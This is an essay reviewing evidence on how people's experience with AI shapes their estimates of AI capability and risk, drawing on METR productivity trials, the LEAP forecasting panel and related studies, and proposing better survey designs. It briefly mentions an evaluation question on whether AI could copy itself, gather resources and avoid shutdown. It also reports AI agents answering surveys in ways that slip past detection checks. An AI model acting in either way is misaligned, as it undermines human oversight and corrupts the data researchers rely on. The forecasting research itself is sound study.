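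Experience may now go out of date faster than it used to. METR spent 11 weeks studying progress at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If so, six-month-old experience is about as outdated as year-old experience used to be. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

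There is little good evidence on which models ordinary people have tried. Most people in Haslberger and colleagues' British study probably knew only GPT-3.5, which was already weaker than the best model available in 2023.

Even technical workers have used agents only briefly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used AI for programming for 19 months, but had used agents for only seven months. Workers with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains from them, as did users of the programming agents Claude Code or Codex, though selection could explain both links.

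No published survey appears to compare what free and paid users believe AI can do. Such a survey would also have a selection problem. Researchers could avoid it by giving a random half of free users a paid subscription for a month, then asking both groups to predict how well the best current model would do on a set of tasks.

People who get access to a better model may still not notice the improvement, because it makes no visible difference to many everyday tasks. A student who found GPT-4's summaries of textbook chapters good enough in 2023 would see little difference in those from a far stronger model. If an agent finishes a programming job in an hour, a programmer who knows it used to take a week will notice, but someone who has never programmed may not realise that this is remarkable. People can also learn about progress without using the models themselves, as Dwarkesh Patel did from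 AI's results in mathematics.

### Feeling faster

In a randomised trial published by METR, experienced developers thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects (software whose code is public). The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

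| | Change in the time a task takes when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it took about 80. Their estimate of the time saved fell by only four percentage points after they did the tasks.

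One likely reason is that developers never do the same task both with and without AI. They remember the AI producing 50 lines of code in seconds, but have to guess how long writing them alone would have taken. Waiting for the model or correcting its code may also feel less tiring than writing the code, and so seem to take less time.

The developers were wrong about time saved, which is different from being wrong about what the model can do. Someone could know which functions Claude writes correctly and still underestimate how long it takes to check them. The trial is strong evidence that users can overestimate how useful AI is to them, but only indirect evidence that they overestimate its abilities.

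METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the finding that AI slows developers down. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been tiny. But even if it was only 2%, the developers' estimate would be wrong by 22 percentage points.

A second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, pointed towards a real speed-up. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it was hampered because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

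METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% among ten developers from the first trial and by 4% among 47 new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

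So the 2025 slowdown is of little use for judging current tools, and a developer who still cites it as proof that AI wastes time is relying on outdated evidence. The developers' reluctance to work without AI also shows how a mistaken belief can persist. People who are sure that AI makes them much faster stop working without it, so they never get the comparison that could prove them wrong.

Later self-reports were much more positive. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day, although the project hardly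 needed one.

METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been the most willing to answer.

Developers can also misjudge how much their company gains from AI, even when they judge their own speed correctly. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the amount of software produced didn't increase as much. With agents, code review limited the gains because colleagues took longer to check the code, made more comments and asked for changes more often. A developer who writes code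 twice as fast with an agent may not notice the extra work for reviewers.

### Would better beliefs about ability change risk estimates?

Evidence can probably correct some of these mistakes. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. METR tentatively suggests that this is because the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates. They may also have adjusted too far, or done work that AI helps with less.

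It is less clear whether such corrections would change how dangerous people think AI is. No published experiment appears to have corrected people's beliefs about what AI can do and then asked them how likely a specified harm is. Haslberger's follow-up study on expert forecasts comes fairly close, but it is about jobs and welfare policy.

In theory, the effect of underestimating a model on perceived risk should depend on the harm. Suppose the user who put the chance that a model was capable at 4%, when it should have been 29%, thinks that a capable model has a 10% chance of causing mass unemployment and a weak one a 1% chance. They would estimate the risk at about 1.3%, rather than the 3.6% they would reach with the correct belief about the model.

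People who underestimate a model's capability tend to overestimate the harms that come from its mistakes. If they think a capable model has a 1% chance of giving a patient dangerous advice and a weak one a 5% chance, they would estimate the risk at 4.8% instead of 3.9%. Learning that the model is better than they thought should make them more worried about unemployment and less worried about medical advice. A survey that asked only about "the risks of AI" could easily find no change, because the two effects could cancel out.

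Correcting people's beliefs about what AI can do also wouldn't change how they judge its risks if their reasons don't depend on those beliefs. Someone who expects governments to use AI for surveillance may think today's models are already good enough for that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible because people can always switch a computer off will probably still think so after seeing a more capable model.

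Researchers could test this directly by asking people to predict how often a current frontier model completes various tasks, telling a random half of them the true figures, and then asking everyone how likely several specific harms are. The sample should include both people who guess too high and people who guess too low. If beliefs about ability drive risk estimates, learning the true figures should make those who underestimated the model more worried about mass unemployment and those who overestimated it less worried. If both groups become more worried, the likelier explanation is that being told about AI's abilities is alarming in itself.

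## What this means for eliciting forecasts about AI

Elicitation is how researchers get forecasts from people, including whom they ask, what they show them first and how they pose the question. Experience with AI matters here because someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has very different evidence from someone who gave an agent a day's work last week. How a forecasting panel should handle this is less obvious, since hands-on use can correct mistaken beliefs about what AI can do but can also make people like AI more.

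### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The respondents were 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy; 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments); and 1,400 members of the American public.

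Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Respondents see background information, past figures where these exist and the rules for deciding what happened. When the answer is a quantity, they usually give 25th and 75th percentiles and a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the most accurate forecasters can win prizes.

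Murphy and colleagues checked whether the experts who answered resembled those they had invited. About 28% of those who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results. The researchers also weighted the experts by age, gender, education, continent and years of experience, and the public by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and political party.

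LEAP did not weight its expert or public samples by AI use. Working at a leading lab is a poor proxy for AI use, because a professor may use the same models every day. The omission could matter more for the public sample, which LEAP recruited mostly from people who had worked hard on the Institute's earlier online projects. Participants in paid online studies tend to have more experience of AI than other Americans, and weighting by age and education would correct for only part of that difference.

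Other surveys, such as the one by Dreksler and colleagues, have recorded how often people use generative AI, but frequency alone would not distinguish someone who uses a free chatbot ten times a day from someone who supervises ten agents.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most LEAP forecasts that we can already check were too low. The figures in the table come from Murphy and colleagues, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd is a member of the panel.

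| What LEAP asked about | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
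| Share of work done with help from AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Those executives can try models before the public does, but they also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress.

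The record probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. If someone predicts a score of 75% by 2030, we can find out in 2026 that this was too low, but not until 2030 that it was too high. The forecasts that have already been proven wrong will therefore mostly be too cautious. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

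The forecasts of AI use at work show how much answers depend on the starting figure respondents are given. LEAP told respondents that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same study put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%. People who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected use to double. If the 5.7% figure is comparable, use actually rose by about 40%. They overestimated growth, but their forecast was still too low because the starting figure was too low.

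More experience of AI might not have prevented the largest error, on FrontierMath, because LEAP generally gave respondents past scores and the difficulty was in predicting later ones. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who expects another two points every six months would predict 10%. Using the model that scores 2% would not reveal which forecast is right.

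Forecasts about famous mathematical problems were even further off. According to Todd, the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, though a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

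An earlier tournament gives no clear sign that experts forecast better than generalists. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so few participants could have had much experience with chatbots. It is also unclear whether people who are good at short-term questions are better judges of long-term risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute says it hopes to learn more as questions about 2030 resolve.

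LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it is better suited than a single survey to studying the effects of use. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. If LEAP had data on which respondents started using agents in those nine months, it could check whether their ratings rose more than other respondents' did. This would be better evidence than a single survey provides, although the new users might have changed their minds anyway.

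### Arguments and hands-on use

A panel could also try to improve forecasts by having people discuss the arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 participants who were concerned about AI were experts, many with links to effective altruism. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

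Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was therefore still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

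Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the change came from outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The participants also looked for questions, mostly to be settled by 2030, whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Using a 2026 model for an afternoon is unlikely to narrow the gap much more than learning what AI can do in 2030 would. The groups disagreed about more general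 matters, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. They gave much closer probabilities that AI would do severe harm of some kind over the next thousand years (30% and 40%).

People who know less about the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a survey at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

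Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
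| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from one range's midpoint to another's. The average rose by just 6 percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

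The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt pressure to give higher numbers afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers gave the talk.

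The Harvard audience thought AI was more dangerous after an hour of argument, while the British participants who had just used ChatGPT were less likely than the others to call AI a serious threat. The audiences, questions and years were different, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects. But a panel that gives newcomers both a reading list about AI risk and a session with a chatbot should test their effects separately, because the two could move estimates in opposite directions and the panel could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

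### Splitting the question

People can change their minds about AI without changing their overall risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI will cause a catastrophe only if it gains some capability by 2040, such as running a large company without help. The forecaster then spends a day with a frontier model, which performs better than expected but also follows instructions and takes no drastic action without approval.

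| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI gains the capability by 2040 | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 10% | 5% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 3% | 3% |

A survey that asked only for the overall chance would find no effect, even though the forecaster had doubled one estimate and halved the other. The separate answers also show what might change the forecaster's mind next. Evidence that AI progress is slowing should now reduce the overall estimate more in relative terms, because the forecaster is now more confident in fast progress.

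The Institute has asked split questions about biological risk. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

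OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already met that condition by matching such a team on the test, though most of the experts expected this only after 2030. Their mistake may have greatly lowered their overall estimates. If someone puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability, the chance they give the ability must be at most 20% to be consistent, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what the experts believed. Someone who learned that the condition had been met might also decide that passing the test matters less than they had thought.

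Anyone asking a panel what would happen if AI could do something should first ask the panelists whether AI can already do it. Panelists who wrongly answer no may be right about how dangerous the capability would be and still give the wrong overall estimate.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for separate risk forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Persuading an expert that progress will be rapid could therefore raise their risk estimate considerably, even if they didn't change their mind about how dangerous such AI would be.

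The public expected less harm from AI than experts did, but was also less hopeful about it. The public's median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In the previous survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. General liking for AI would not explain both answers, because the experts were more hopeful but expected more harm. Both answers would make sense if the public expected AI to be less powerful, because weaker AI would do less good and less damage.

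Split questions can also go wrong. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that even the slow scenario in LEAP's progress scenarios included contested developments, such as a household robot. A respondent who expects less progress than that still has to choose the slow scenario. When a scenario bundles several developments, it is also hard to know which of them changed the risk estimate.

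Researchers should multiply each person's two probabilities before averaging across people. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of the capability and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, while another gives 10% and 20%. Their overall estimates are 0.9% and 2%, which average 1.45%. Multiplying the average answers, 50% and 10.5%, would give 5.25%, well above either forecaster's estimate.

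### When the answer comes from a chatbot

Respondents who use chatbots can ask them for the answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes the answer they would probably get. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the same question about extinction or severe disempowerment that 1,321 AI researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

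The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks they are unlikely to have reached it independently, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. They may be repeating an average of what people have written, as modified by their developers. The typical estimate also varied somewhat by model. It was 7% for the cheapest and 13% for the most expensive, so a panel whose members buy better subscriptions could report more risk for that reason alone.

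If each of those AI researchers had consulted a model and moved halfway towards 10%, their median would have risen from 5% to 7.5%, while their average would have fallen from 16.2% to 13.1%. The spread of their answers would have halved. Readers could easily think the experts were converging on the truth. Later models might then learn from the published survey, which would make the models' agreement look better supported than it is.

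Someone with little time might make better short-term forecasts by consulting a good AI system. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is a statistical tie. But a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the top ten, and a good record on questions that resolve within months doesn't establish accuracy about extinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting, which split questions require, among the AI abilities that researchers still need to test.

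A panel could ask respondents for an estimate before they consult any AI, then let them consult one and answer again. The first answer would show what they thought themselves, and the difference would show how much the AI swayed them. This depends on respondents honestly not consulting an AI before their first answer, and they may already have seen AI-generated estimates elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes some on a dashboard introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

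Some respondents may have an AI agent answer the survey for them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on a survey that had asked 3,242 Americans about AI. Each agent completed it 40 times without help. The running costs ranged from a little electricity to $1.81 per survey, less than the $8 that LEAP pays members of the public.

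Every agent failed at least one of the researchers' checks, but no single check reliably caught every agent. The agents differed most from humans in their written answers. Their answers about how much they trusted AI and how often they used it were much closer to those of humans, so those answers could not be used to identify them. Such agents still seem rare on most survey platforms, though they may become more common as costs fall.

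LEAP's written explanations may therefore help reveal agents. But LEAP awards prizes for the best explanations, which gives people a reason to let a chatbot write them. A person might make a forecast carefully and use a chatbot only to tidy the English, so excluding everyone whose prose looks artificial would discard some real opinions. It would be better to ask forecasters what they used AI for and to interview a random sample of them about their reasoning.

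### Recording use and testing a session

The easiest improvement would be to ask respondents which model they last used, when they used it, whether they pay for it, and whether they use chatbots or agents. The longest task they have successfully given to AI would be a better measure of their experience than how often they use it. Because people choose how they use AI, these answers can't show how use affects forecasts, but they would show whether many panel members knew only old models.

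Panels should also measure what people believe AI can do now. LEAP usually shows people the current figure before asking for a forecast. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it means LEAP can't tell who was wrong about the current figure. LEAP could ask people to guess it first, ideally with a short time limit because some would look it up.

A panel could go further and give everyone a standard session with a frontier model. The choice of tasks would matter a lot. People judge AI by what humans find difficult, so a few spectacular successes or silly mistakes could mislead them. Drawing tasks at random from a large set would be fairer, but one session is still a small sample. If a model succeeds at half of all such tasks, about one person in six would see it complete three or fewer out of ten, and another one in six would see seven or more. The researchers should therefore also tell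 people the overall success rate.

Before making a hands-on session standard, a panel should test its effect on forecasts by randomly assigning people to one of three groups. One group would use the model, a second would spend the same amount of time reading about the same tasks and results, and a third would do something unrelated to AI. Comparing the first two would show whether using the model affects forecasts differently from reading about it. The other two groups could have the session after giving their forecasts, so nobody would miss out.

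LEAP may have enough experts and members of the public for this, but it has too few superforecasters. If it gave the session to a random half of its members, then with the usual 80% power it could detect an effect as small as about 0.30 standard deviations among the 339 experts and 0.15 among the 1,400 members of the public. Among the 60 superforecasters, the effect would have to be about 0.72 to be detected, which is implausibly large. Splitting members three ways instead of two would make each comparison less precise.

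Asking for forecasts before the session as well as after would make it possible to detect smaller effects. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the smallest detectable effect by 40%, to about 0.18 for the experts. But people who have just written down 5% may stick to it to seem consistent, or guess that the researchers want them to change it. LEAP could avoid this by using answers from a survey several months earlier. It would still need a comparison group, because news might have changed people's forecasts in the meantime.

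Researchers should look at relative changes as well as absolute ones. If nine people double their risk estimates from 0.1% to 0.2% and a tenth person goes from 20% to 19%, the group's average falls slightly, although nearly everyone has become more worried.

Money is not a serious obstacle. LEAP pays experts about $167 for a 44-minute survey, or roughly $227 an hour. At that rate, an hour's session for half the experts would cost about $39,000, plus the cost of running the model. Persuading busy people to give up another hour would be harder, especially if they dislike AI. If the experts who dislike AI dropped out, the panel would look friendlier to AI after the session even if nobody had changed their mind.

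### Learning and liking

The main objection to a chatbot session is that it may change forecasts for the wrong reason. People learn what the model can do, but they may also come to like it and so think AI is safer, as the affect heuristic predicts. If forecasters relied on that liking instead of their outdated beliefs, their forecasts would not necessarily be more accurate.

Researchers could test whether liking a chatbot lowers people's estimates of AI risk by giving everyone the same tasks and nearly the same answers, but from a friendly model for a random half and a curt one for the rest. Lower estimates in the friendly half would suggest that it does. Kirk and colleagues could control warmth because they had access to the internals of an open model. With most frontier models, researchers would have to use written instructions, and they should check that a curt manner doesn't make the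 answers worse.

Another test is to ask people in advance how they would respond to different results. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It asked 77 forecasters what the trial would find and how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Before a session with a model, a respondent might say that their estimate would rise to 4% if the model completed most of the tasks and fall to 2% if it didn't. If the model completed nearly all of them and the estimate fell to 2% anyway, something other than the task results must have changed it. The respondent may have come to like the model, but they may also have found a good reason they hadn't thought of, such as how readily the model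 accepted correction.

Researchers could help to separate these explanations by asking how likely AI is to gain an ability by some date and, separately, how likely harm is if it does. Learning that a model is more capable than expected should mainly raise the first estimate, while liking the model should mainly lower the second. Researchers could also ask about a harm that people learn nothing about from the session, such as governments using AI for surveillance. If that estimate fell after a pleasant hour of programming, the change would be hard to explain as learning.

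Accuracy is the most important test, but the panel can measure it only on questions that resolve soon. After the session, everyone could predict how well the next few models will do on several benchmarks, how many companies will adopt agents and what those agents will cost. If people who attended the hands-on session predict better than those who only read about the results, they learned something useful from it. If they predict no better but give lower chances of catastrophe, the panel has little reason to prefer their estimates.
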